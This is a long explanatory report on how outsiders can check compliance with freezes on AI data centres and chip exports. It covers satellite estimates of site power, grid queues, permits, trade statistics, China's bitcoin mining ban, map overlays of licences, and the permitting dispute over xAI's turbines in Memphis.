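Manufacturers' specifications imply that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, but the errors have been smaller in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch obtained the real cooling capacity. Elsewhere, its predictions were 77% to 118% of a reference value, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model will probably be somewhat less accurate on new sites. Another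 Epoch analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's model first gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, and the model doesn't cover them.

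Documents narrow the range of power estimates made from images. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. The estimates were between 139 and 190 megawatts, some from company reports and others from Epoch's own models, and Epoch settled on 147. Air permits list backup generators, which provide another check, though at the largest AI sites the generators' combined capacity is increasingly below peak demand.

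Epoch AI's map covers 99 data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts in total. Epoch estimates that this was 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the share was about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The map leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and planned ones where building has not begun, so a site can exist without appearing on it.

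### A 40-megawatt site and a 50-megawatt limit

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch calculated a capacity of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published capacity of 300. That range runs from two-thirds to five-thirds of the published figure, which for a 40-megawatt site would mean 27 to 67 megawatts. Images alone could not show whether such a site was covered by New York's executive order, which applies from 50 megawatts.

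Epoch's factor of 1.4 gives a narrower range, from 29 to 56 megawatts, but that still includes the limit of 50. An estimate would have to be above about 70 megawatts or below about 36 for an outsider to say with reasonable confidence which side of the limit the site is on. Even these margins are slightly too narrow, because the factor applies to IT power and converting to total power adds error. A site the size of Colossus is easier to classify, because even 200 megawatts is four times the limit.

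Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* estimates that a data centre in Sines, Portugal, has 33 megawatts of IT power, or 46 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. If New York's 50-megawatt limit applied there, a small error in the estimate or a cooling system that used slightly more power could determine whether the site exceeded it. Images also show what look like two buildings under construction on an adjacent plot, and land clearing further east. Once the new buildings have cooling equipment, the whole site may be well past 50 megawatts.

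Cooling equipment at least indicates a site's capacity, which is what the order limits. Average consumption is typically only 60–80% of capacity, so a 60-megawatt site might appear to be below the limit from its electricity bill, whereas counting its chillers would give a rough estimate of the full 60 megawatts.

### Late projects

In 2026 the Financial Times published an analysis by SynMax, which tracks construction with satellite images. SynMax found signs of delay at about 40% of American AI data centre projects and expected major ones involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others to finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax also found that 60% of the projects due the following year had not begun construction. It estimated when each site would finish by comparing the progress visible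 in its images with benchmarks from IIR Energy, an industry research group, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

Four companies told the newspaper that their projects were on schedule. After Ajman, such denials shouldn't count for much without evidence, but SynMax's finding has weaknesses too. The benchmarks help analysts estimate when a half-built hall will be finished, but they don't confirm that the analysts judged its progress correctly. SynMax also sells its data to investors, who pay for news of delays. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* advertises one or two thermal drone flights a week to check the satellite images, at sites that subscribers can suggest. A separate report by the data firm Sightline Climate supports SynMax's finding. It found that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity planned worldwide for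 2026 was still at the announcement stage with no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Many data centre projects run late even without a freeze, so an empty site is weak evidence that officials are honouring one. Executives blamed the delays on shortages of labour, power and equipment, as well as on permits and local opposition. Delays also mean that projects licensed before the freeze will still be under construction long after the cut-off, and outsiders who know only the original schedules may mistake them for new ones.

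### What stays hidden

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips under a roof, but says they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI is more confident, arguing in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a company can't easily hide the massive chillers a large site needs, and that images combined with permits and hardware specifications give capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins". The range for Colossus suggests that this is truer of the best-documented sites than of others.

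Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. That matters little for New York's order, which concerns a data centre's size and doesn't treat AI data centres differently, so an outsider doesn't need to know which chips are inside. The Sanders bill in the US Senate would be much harder to check because it would also stop upgrades. An operator could replace old chips with new ones that do twice the computing for the same power, and the outside of the building would not change.

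Small data centres and converted buildings are also harder to identify from above. A company that moves servers into an existing office or factory clears no land and lays no foundations, so images don't show these early signs. A large converted site still needs cooling and power equipment outdoors. Colossus, for example, is a converted factory with clearly visible chillers and substations. A small data centre may have no outdoor equipment that distinguishes it from an ordinary office.

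### Finding unknown sites and watching known ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for an observer who doesn't know its location to miss it. It puts the threshold at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size may occupy only about 2,000 square metres but need a cooling-tower array or a large water-cooled chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of them beside a small building stands out. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

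A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this account. Image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Most of the freezes with a size limit set it at 20 megawatts or more, well above the sizes the software missed. Oregon's freeze covers data centres of any size, so images would not reveal some of the sites it covers.

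Recognising known data centres is easier than finding new ones, though, because a search also produces false alarms. Suppose a state has 20,000 large buildings, five of which are undeclared data centres, and detection software flags all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Someone would then have to check about 200 false alarms to identify the five real sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection largely conceptual for now, and doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large sites without a clue to their location.

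Epoch's analysts mostly discovered data centres by following up written sources. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They then searched Madison County on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like ones they had already identified as Amazon's in Indiana. They found other sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

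Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses images this way to plan its nuclear inspections, but journalists and campaign groups have no inspectors to send. A government that has promised its rivals a freeze might have reason to build underground, while a developer in a county with a six-month freeze has little. A foreign state should therefore be less reassured than the county's residents when images show nothing suspicious.

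Watching known sites is much easier, and for most American freezes it would cover the projects that people are worried about. In New York, an outsider could start with the 30 pending applications, get an image of each site taken close to the cut-off, and check the free Sentinel-2 images every few weeks. At $1,000 an image, sharp pictures of all 30 sites would cost $30,000, but if the free images showed changes at only two, pictures of those would cost $2,000. This routine would catch new halls and large extensions, but it would miss servers being added to a finished hall unless the company also had to add cooling or power equipment outside.

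## Electricity, trade and network records as a second check

Satellite images may not show that a company has filled a finished hall with servers, but the company still has to buy, power and cool them. Utilities, customs offices, environmental agencies and stock-market regulators keep records of these activities for their own purposes. Few of these records can prove a breach alone. They are useful mainly because the licensing agency doesn't control them.

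### The queue for a grid connection

To connect a large site to the grid, a developer files a request with the utility or grid operator, which adds the request to an interconnection queue and studies what new lines and substations the site would need. Developers often file years before the site opens, so the queue is one of the earliest records of a project. Some operators list each request with its date, size and county, while others publish only totals.

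New York's grid connection queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests in May 2026, according to the governor's order, which DLA Piper cites. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined in 2025. Facilities Dive reports that the grid operator's list of large projects grew from six in 2022, totalling about 1.045 gigawatts, to 48, totalling about 12 gigawatts.

Much of the capacity in the queue will probably never be built. A request costs little compared with a data centre, and a developer who is still comparing sites may file several. If a company wants one 300-megawatt site and asks for power in three counties, the queue grows by 900 megawatts. New York's freeze also doesn't cover grid requests, so the queue could double without anyone breaking the freeze. The governor counted 30 pending state permit applications in July, so at least 18 of the 48 proposals in the queue had none.

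An outsider learns more from a project's progress through the connection queue than from the queue's total size. A developer that pays a large deposit or signs a connection agreement after the cut-off probably expects to build, and the outsider can ask which licence it is relying on. The date of the request is also useful. If a developer claims that construction was well under way by June but it first asked for power in September, the claim needs explaining, unless the site will generate its own power.

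### Metered use, and Durham County's problem

A utility's meter records how much electricity a site consumes, but utilities normally treat a customer's readings as confidential, so outsiders get totals for a whole utility or region. The US Energy Information Administration publishes each utility's annual sales, usually in the following autumn.

These totals can reveal a data centre if the utility is small. Suppose a town's utility sold 100,000 megawatt-hours last year and 300,000 this year. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, the increase equals a constant load of about 23 megawatts, which is hard to explain by hot weather. At a utility that serves millions of people, the same increase would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in demand. Like the EU's national totals, these figures can't separate new sites from old ones that are filling up.

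Local governments often have no better access. Durham County, North Carolina, voted four to one in 2026 for a nine-month freeze on large data centres. Commissioner Larissa Williamson said during the debate that she didn't know how the county would check that operators used only the electricity they had certified, since "we have no enforcement powers over the electrical usage", according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*. Residents are unlikely to be able to check a limit on electricity if the county can't enforce it.

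The freeze that Durham adopted exempts data centres that are smaller than 100,000 square feet, use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. An outsider can check the floor area from a building permit or an aerial image, and the other two conditions mostly from permits, without a meter reading. But an exempt building full of AI servers could use more electricity than a much larger one that the freeze stops.

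### On-site power and other permits

Grid records don't show a data centre that generates all its own electricity, and they understate the electricity use of one that generates some of it. This matters most for a freeze imposed through the grid, like the Texas pause on grid approvals.

Gas turbines and diesel engines usually need an air permit before they can be installed. The state or regional environmental agency keeps the permit on file and often publishes a draft before installation is allowed. The permit lists the machines and may limit their running hours, which helps an outsider tell backup from main supply. Generators permitted to run 100 hours a year are for emergencies, while turbines permitted to run all 8,760 hours are probably the site's power station. However, the permit shows only the most a company may run, and the company may install the machines late or never. Solar panels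 and batteries don't need an air permit.

Water permits, issued by a state agency or the local water utility, allow a rough estimate of the size of a site that cools by evaporation. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed 50 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would use up about 1.8 million litres a day. A request for twice as much suggests a site of up to 100 megawatts. Actual use normally appears only in annual reports, months after the year ends. The method fails for closed-loop and air-cooled sites, which may use little more water than an office.

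City and county building departments hold building permits, which usually become public within days or weeks. The permits give the floor area and often the value of the work. Their main advantage over satellite images is that they also cover indoor work. If a company obtains an electrical permit for new switchgear in a hall that opened two years ago, it is probably adding servers. Inspections are dated too, so a foundation inspection on 3 June is better evidence that construction had begun by July than two cloudy satellite images. But a permit may describe a data centre as a warehouse, and projects on federal land may not need a local permit.

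Company accounts are published later, typically up to six weeks after the end of a quarter in the United States. They show what a listed company spent on buildings and equipment, and what it has committed to buy or lease. Directors can face penalties for misleading investors, so these figures are more trustworthy than a press release. However, the accounts rarely identify a single site, and a private company may publish nothing. Documents for a bond sale or a local tax break may contain more about a particular project.

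### Comparing two countries' trade records

When goods cross a border, customs offices on both sides usually record them. Economists call the two sets of figures mirror statistics. If one country records $500 million of exports to another, and the second records $530 million of imports from the first, the freight and insurance that importers normally include could explain the difference. If the second country records $900 million, the exporter's figures are incomplete or the two offices classify the goods differently.

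A foreign government could check a freeze on export licences by comparing the exporting country's trade figures with the importing country's. The exporting state may have reason to hide a shipment, but it doesn't control the importer's customs office. Both countries' figures usually appear within a month or two.

The method has two serious weaknesses for AI chips. First, international customs codes group AI processors with ordinary computer parts. Value per kilogram can help distinguish them, because AI chips are worth far more by weight than cheap circuit boards, but a mixed shipment would hide the difference. Second, the chips seldom travel straight from the country that licenses their sale to the buyer. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan. A chip sold to China under a US licence may never enter the United States, so it would be missing from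 US export figures even if nobody had concealed it. It is better to compare Taiwan's exports with China's imports for these chips, and to include Hong Kong's separate trade figures.

### Chip export licences for China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier export limits. The government apparently granted no licences until the summer, so the requirement worked as a freeze for a few months.

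Outsiders learned from public statements roughly when the freeze ended. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which the government would take 15% of the revenue. Neither statement gave the number of licences or named the buyers.

Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April, all before the licence requirement took effect, and no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. In late August its finance chief said that some Chinese customers had received licences in the previous few weeks but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. Anyone relying on trade figures would have seen no shipments and concluded that the freeze was still in force, even though licences had been issued. Nvidia had also sold about $650 million of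 H20s to a customer outside China, so treating all H20 revenue as Chinese would have wrongly suggested that the freeze had been broken.

In the quarter that ended in October, H20 sales came to only about $50 million. Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, so the low figure doesn't show that Washington was refusing licences. It is hard to tell an exporter's freeze from an importer's boycott using sales figures alone.

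In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export the H200, a more powerful chip, to China, and began considering each application separately. The new rule required independent testing in the United States before export. Mirror statistics should work better for these chips because they have to enter and leave the country, and US figures list re-exports of foreign goods separately. In February Nvidia told investors that the government had approved small amounts but that the company had earned no revenue from them, so licences again existed before any trade record could show them.

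The licence files contain the answers to most of these questions, but they stay confidential unless officials decide that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask for them, so an outsider with a well-founded suspicion may do better to take it to a committee than to the Commerce Department.

Re-export and smuggling limit what even perfect licence files could show. A distributor can lawfully buy chips for Malaysia and then send them on to China without permission. The purchase appears in Nvidia's accounts as an ordinary sale outside China, and the onward shipment may not appear anywhere. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips unlawfully, allegedly by relabelling the goods and misdescribing them on shipping papers. If customs offices in the exporting and importing countries receive the same false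 description, their figures will agree. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without any chip entering China.

A government may care about quantities of chips too small to show up in any of these records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would use about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out in national trade figures or a utility's sales. To find existing chips, the proposal would combine supply-chain tracking and power monitoring with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work, much of which is open only to states.

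### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the best-known case in which outsiders used network data to check a ban on computing. The hashrate is the number of guesses that miners' computers make each second at bitcoin's puzzle. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from bitcoin's public ledger, which shows how hard the puzzles are and how quickly miners solve them, but not where the miners are.

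The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, used data from mining pools to locate cryptocurrency miners. A pool combines the work of many miners and divides the rewards. When a miner connects to the pool's servers, the pool receives an IP address, the number that identifies the connection and usually indicates its country. Each pool added up its miners' computing power, or hashrate, by country and sent the totals to Cambridge, which never saw the addresses. The researchers combined the pools' totals and scaled them up to the whole network.

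This method works only if the addresses are accurate and the pools are typical. The participating pools handled between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them were once headquartered in China. Miners can hide their location by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy to route their traffic through a computer elsewhere. One pool's data placed so much mining in China's Zhejiang province that the researchers reassigned it to other provinces.

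China's share of the worldwide hashrate had been as high as 75.53% in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). In mid-2021 the Chinese authorities cracked down on Bitcoin mining, which they called "extremely harmful" and a threat to their climate goals (Morris, 2022). The worldwide hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, and the mining pools reported almost no mining in China in July or August. Rauchs took this to confirm that Chinese miners had stopped at the same time. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner*, wrote that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there.

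Both articles appeared on 13 October 2021. The next data, released seven months later, put China at 30.47 EH/s in September 2021, or 22.29% of the world total, and at 21.11% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The reported figure of zero was therefore already out of date when the articles appeared. China also followed its crackdowns with a blanket ban that September, Forkast notes.

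The researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had used foreign proxies at first and switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. In August, Germany and Ireland had together appeared to host about 9% of the world's hashrate, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

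The published figures support this explanation. The US share in August, 42.74 EH/s or 35.40%, implies a world total of about 121 EH/s, and China's September figures imply about 137 EH/s. The world total therefore rose by only about 16 EH/s while China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s, so reported mining in the rest of the world must have fallen by more than 14 EH/s. The industry outside China was generally expanding, so although some miners there may have switched off, much of the fall was probably Chinese mining that the pools had wrongly attributed to other countries.

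A VPN, however, changes a miner's apparent country but not the worldwide hashrate, so the 38% fall in June means that a great many machines really did stop. The crackdown was effective at first, but much less complete than the reported figure of zero implied.

Miners normally have a reason not to mask their location, because sending traffic through a distant server delays their answers and costs them money. A ban gives them a much stronger reason to mask it. This kind of location data is therefore least reliable just after a ban begins, when outsiders most want to know whether the ban is working.

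### Estimates since the ban

Cambridge's map stops in January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) calls it outdated and relies instead on a survey of 49 mining companies, which together had 48% of the world's hashrate. None of the hashrate they reported was in China, but this is little evidence of whether mining continues there, because a company breaking a ban is unlikely to answer a survey.

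More recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Its Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and use of the software that runs them. This makes the estimates less dependent on IP addresses, but Luxor doesn't give the weights there, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures. It put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) put it at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s, which was the third-largest share in the world five years into the ban. China's hashrate was then nearly four times its September 2021 level, but mining machines have become more efficient, so electricity use will have grown by less.

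Outside observers seem unable to tell where in China most of this Bitcoin mining takes place. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that sources in the equipment trade repeatedly pointed to Xinjiang, but the region covers 1.6 million square kilometres and the newsletter could not verify the claim. The data can show that a national ban is being broken even when they don't identify any of the mines.

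Such estimates are easy to misread, as two other countries show. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025, yet its estimated hashrate rose from about 17 EH/s around then to 27.5 EH/s in January 2026, before falling to 23. Philpot writes that the freeze "finally caps expansion", which suggests that miners were still installing machines under permits they already had. Venezuela's estimate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s even as the country reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026. An analyst Philpot quotes thinks the state runs most of the mining there and aims its enforcement at private miners on the residential grid.

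AI data centres are harder to track this way because they don't join public pools, and no ledger records how much computing they do worldwide. Large cloud companies publish lists of the internet addresses that each of their regions uses, so a new region may reveal that a data centre has opened to customers. A site used only by its owner might not appear in these lists.

### Estimating the sites that nobody has found

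An outsider with two lists of data centres can estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by marking one catch and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose analysts find 40 data centres in satellite images and 30 in grid records, and 20 sites are on both lists. The grid records include 20 of the 40 sites found in images, or half. If they include half of all sites, then the 30 on the grid list are half the total, which must be 60. In general,

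N = (a × b) ÷ c

where a and b are the lengths of the two lists, c is the number of sites on both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different sites, so about 10 are on neither. With lists this short, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from just over 50 to about 70.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other, but in practice the lists are often linked. Suppose the image analysts found five of the 20 shared sites only because a grid filing told them where to look. Without those five, the images give 35 sites, of which 15 are in the grid records, and the estimate becomes 35 × 30 ÷ 15 = 70. The two lists still contain 50 different sites between them, so the estimated number missing from both doubles from 10 to 20.

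The lists can also be linked when nobody has shared information, because large sites are easier to find by either method. If there are 50 large and 50 small data centres, and each method finds 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones, each list has 50 sites. The overlap should be about 32 large sites and two small ones, so the formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, when the true total is 100. Estimating the two sizes separately corrects this, giving 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 large sites and 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50 small ones. In practice, though, the estimate for small sites would be very unreliable because only two of them are in the overlap.

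Other errors make the estimate too high. If six of the 30 grid records are speculative requests for unbuilt sites, no image could match them. Removing them lowers the estimate from 60 to 48, and the estimated number of sites missing from both lists from ten to four. Shell companies cause a similar problem when they make one data centre look like two. Analysts can reduce these errors by matching sites by location and checking that each grid request corresponds to a real building before doing the calculation.

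The formula leaves out any site that neither method could have found, and no correction helps with this. A small data centre in an old office building, running on its own gas engines, would probably be invisible in images and absent from grid records. A third list, taken from air permits, might include it if the owner had applied for a permit.

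## Map overlays: matching observed activity to licences

An outsider with the boundaries of the licensed sites and a list of places where companies are building can overlay the two on a map to see which work no licence covers. This is the most direct test of whether companies are keeping to a freeze, because a register leaves out unlicensed work and images don't show which work is licensed. But it is easy to get wrong, since a licence missing from the data, a misplaced boundary or a wrong date can each look like a breach.

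### From licence files to a sorted list

Licensing offices may give locations as street addresses, coordinates or parcel maps, and the outsider first has to turn them all into outlines in a single coordinate system. In Britain, latitudes and longitudes based on the traditional national survey are about 100 metres off if someone reads them as GPS positions. An address often marks the gate and not the building, so it is better to look up the parcel and use its outline. Comparing the area of each outline with the area stated in the licence catches many mistakes. If the licence is for 400 acres and the outline encloses 40, part of the boundary is probably missing. A site may also have both a county and a state licence, and these should stay separate because a freeze may cover only one of them.

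Each outline then needs the first and last day of its licence's validity, and each amendment becomes a new version with its own dates. Someone who maps only today's register will treat a site that officials enlarged in October as if it had always been that size. Suspensions matter too, since a licence can stay on the register while its holder is barred from using it. If the government has mapped the area under the freeze, as Indonesia has for forest concessions, that map becomes another layer.

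The outsider then adds the observed sites, each with a position error and a range of dates. If the position could be wrong by 30 metres, a building plotted 200 metres outside the boundary is certainly outside, but one plotted 10 metres outside might not be, and the outsider should mark it as unresolved. A site is also unresolved if the licence took effect between the last image of an untouched field and the first image of a cleared one.

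Mapping software then joins the two layers. It can test whether a point lies inside an outline by drawing a straight line outwards from the point and counting how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number of crossings means that the point is inside. The licence must also have been valid at the time and must allow the kind and amount of work shown in the image. For example, a licence for one 40-megawatt hall does not cover a second hall on the same parcel.

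Finally, the outsider sorts the sites into those with a licence, those without one and those that remain unresolved. The unresolved sites need a sharper image or a request for the file, and they don't belong in a published count of breaches.

### What each result proves

Leaving the unresolved sites aside, there are four possible results:

| | Activity visible | No activity visible |
|---|---|---|
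| **Valid licence found** | Lawful, if the work stays within the licence's terms | The holder has not started, or is working out of sight |
| **No licence found** | A possible breach | No sign of a breach, but no proof that officials have issued nothing |

In the first year or two of a freeze, most active sites should have a pre-freeze licence, and building under one is lawful however many new halls appear. But a match doesn't show that the government is honouring the freeze, because the map uses the dates in the register, and a site whose licence officials backdated will look properly licensed.

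Outsiders are looking for activity without a licence, but there are several possible innocent explanations for it. Their list of licences may be incomplete, the project may be exempt, or the work may not need a licence. Even if the company has broken the law, the government has broken the freeze only if officials knew about the work and let it continue.

A licensed site with no activity is worth watching. If its licence is dated after the cut-off and no exemption applies, the government broke the freeze by issuing it, even if no work has started.

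The map is least useful for an empty field with no known licence. If nobody has used a secret licence, the field looks the same as it would without one. Once the holder starts to build, the map shows the site as active and unlicensed, and officials have to produce the licence, admit that there isn't one or refuse to answer. If they produce it, outsiders can check its date against saved copies of the register.

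### Boundaries and occupiers in Indonesia

Even when the map is accurate, the licence holder may not be responsible for what happens inside the boundary. *Overlapping Land Claims Limit the Use of Satellites to Monitor No-Deforestation Commitments* (*Conservation Letters*, 2017) examined land use and fire in and around 163 Indonesian concessions for oil palm and pulpwood. Investigators were already using satellite images and concession maps to name companies that broke the law or their own promises not to clear forest or burn land.

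The study found that the legal boundaries did not match who was using the land. Independent farmers were working inside concessions, and some companies had expanded outside theirs. An investigator who blames a company for all clearing inside its boundary and none outside it will therefore blame it for some clearing by others and miss some of its own. Fire is even harder to attribute, because it can start outside a concession and spread in, and a company that drains peat inside its concession may make fires more likely outside. The study concluded that attributing fire or deforestation in these concessions required detailed field investigations, including into who owned or claimed the land.

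This is a serious problem for naming the culprit, but less so for checking whether clearing has continued. Data centres should also be easier to attribute than cleared forest, since a stranger can't build a large hall on a company's fenced land without the company noticing. But the landowner, licence holder, builder and tenant may be four different companies, so an outsider who finds an unlicensed hall still has to work out which of them needed the licence.

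### Burning on England's peat

An investigation in England shows how an overlay works when a rule has many conditions. In 2021 the UK government partly banned burning heather on peat, which landowners do to produce fresh shoots for grouse. The ban applied only if the burner had no licence, the peat was more than 40 centimetres deep, the land was a Site of Special Scientific Interest also protected under one of two other conservation schemes, and the ground was not too steep or rocky to mow.

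Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, tracked fires through the first burning season under the ban, which began in October 2021. *Using Satellites to Reveal the Burning of the UK's Protected Moorlands*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes the method. The reporters started with heat spots detected by NASA satellites, then searched Sentinel-2 and Planet images for flames, smoke or fresh burn scars near each one. A heat spot can be hundreds of metres off, so the reporters could use it to find a fire but not to decide whose land the fire was on.

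The reporters laid the confirmed burns over official maps of peat depth, blanket bog and protected areas, and added a map of slopes. They used Land Registry outlines and a campaigner's map of grouse moors to find the owners. The campaign group Wild Moors compared 51 of the sites with reports from its volunteers. The reporters also flew drones and measured the peat on a few estates.

The investigation found 251 burns on peatland. About one in five were on land with several kinds of protection, and these are probably the 51 sites. More than 40 were on mapped blanket bog. Most of the burning appeared to be legal, but many burns were in protected areas that the government's own maps marked as deep peat.

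Unearthed called these burns potentially illegal, and its evidence didn't support a stronger claim. Its list of map layers doesn't include licences, so a landowner with permission to burn would have looked the same as one without. A slope map also can't show whether the ground is too rocky to mow. Errors add up when identifying a breach depends on several maps. If each of four maps were right nine times in ten, and their errors were unrelated, all four would be right for only about 66% of burns. The reporters removed one of these uncertainties by measuring the peat on site, but only on the estates they visited.

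Ben Clutterbuck, a peat specialist at Nottingham Trent University, told Unearthed that its method showed remote sensing could identify controlled burns and date them precisely. His endorsement covered detecting the burns, not judging whether they were legal. GIJN gives the government's reasons for the ban but no official response to the findings.

### The Memphis turbines

The best-documented case involving a data centre is about its power supply. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, began operating in June 2024, before the grid could fully supply it, so the company made up the difference with gas turbines. No freeze was in force, but campaigners had to compare the equipment on site with the permits, as they would under a freeze.

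In August 2024, campaigners told the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, that xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines. *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) lists four 16-megawatt turbines and at least 14 smaller ones, reportedly of 2.5 megawatts each, or about 100 megawatts in total. The small turbines seem to have been easier to count than to identify. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unofficial compilation of permit and court documents, reports that a later legal appeal also listed 14 of them, but as a 5.2-megawatt model.

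Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports that aerial photographs of the site taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, about as much as a nearby public gas power plant. The law centre, which represents campaign groups, asked the county to order xAI to stop using the turbines.

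Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied a few days later that the other turbines were in storage. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. An ordinary photograph could not have shown which turbines were running, so the law centre took thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so some of the 33 may not have been running at that moment, but it is very unlikely that 18 of them were in storage.

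### What the county had permitted

The Federation of American Scientists appears to be wrong in writing that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then exceeded that number. The health department said in August 2024 that the turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI first applied the following winter and that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the permit, number 01156-01PC, describes the project as new construction, not as a change to an existing source. The figure of 15 probably comes from the later application.

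The April 2025 count found 35 turbines. If xAI had held permits for 15, the other 20 would have been unlicensed. It held none, so all 35 were unlicensed, and the mayor's answer would not have helped the company even if it had been true.

Both sides agreed that xAI had no permit but disagreed about whether it needed one. A webinar speaker quoted by Willison (2025) argued that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. According to Tennessee Lookout (2025), the county also said that temporary turbines operating for less than a year were exempt, and the campaigners replied that the county's federally approved plan contained no such exemption for large portable turbines.

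Dated images could test the company's case by its own criteria. According to the compilation, fourteen of the small turbines were on site on 12 June 2024 and four on 1 July 2025. If those four had been there throughout, they had stayed 384 days. But the company could have swapped trailer-mounted turbines for others of the same model, and aerial images don't show serial numbers.

The county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. The permit required pollution controls, and the health department said xAI had met all applicable rules, according to Tri-State Defender. A satellite image from 1 July showed at least 24 turbines on site, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

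The permit covered 15 turbines of one particular model. According to the compilation's table, only 11 of the 24 turbines on site were that model, so at least 13 were outside the permit. Subtracting 15 from 24 would have given only nine. An outsider has to match individual machines to the permit rather than compare totals, because a company can stay below the permitted number while running the wrong equipment.

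A later image, from 19 October 2025, showed 12 turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred from this that xAI was now complying. That is plausible, but the count alone doesn't show that the 12 were the permitted model. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* also reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the remaining 15.

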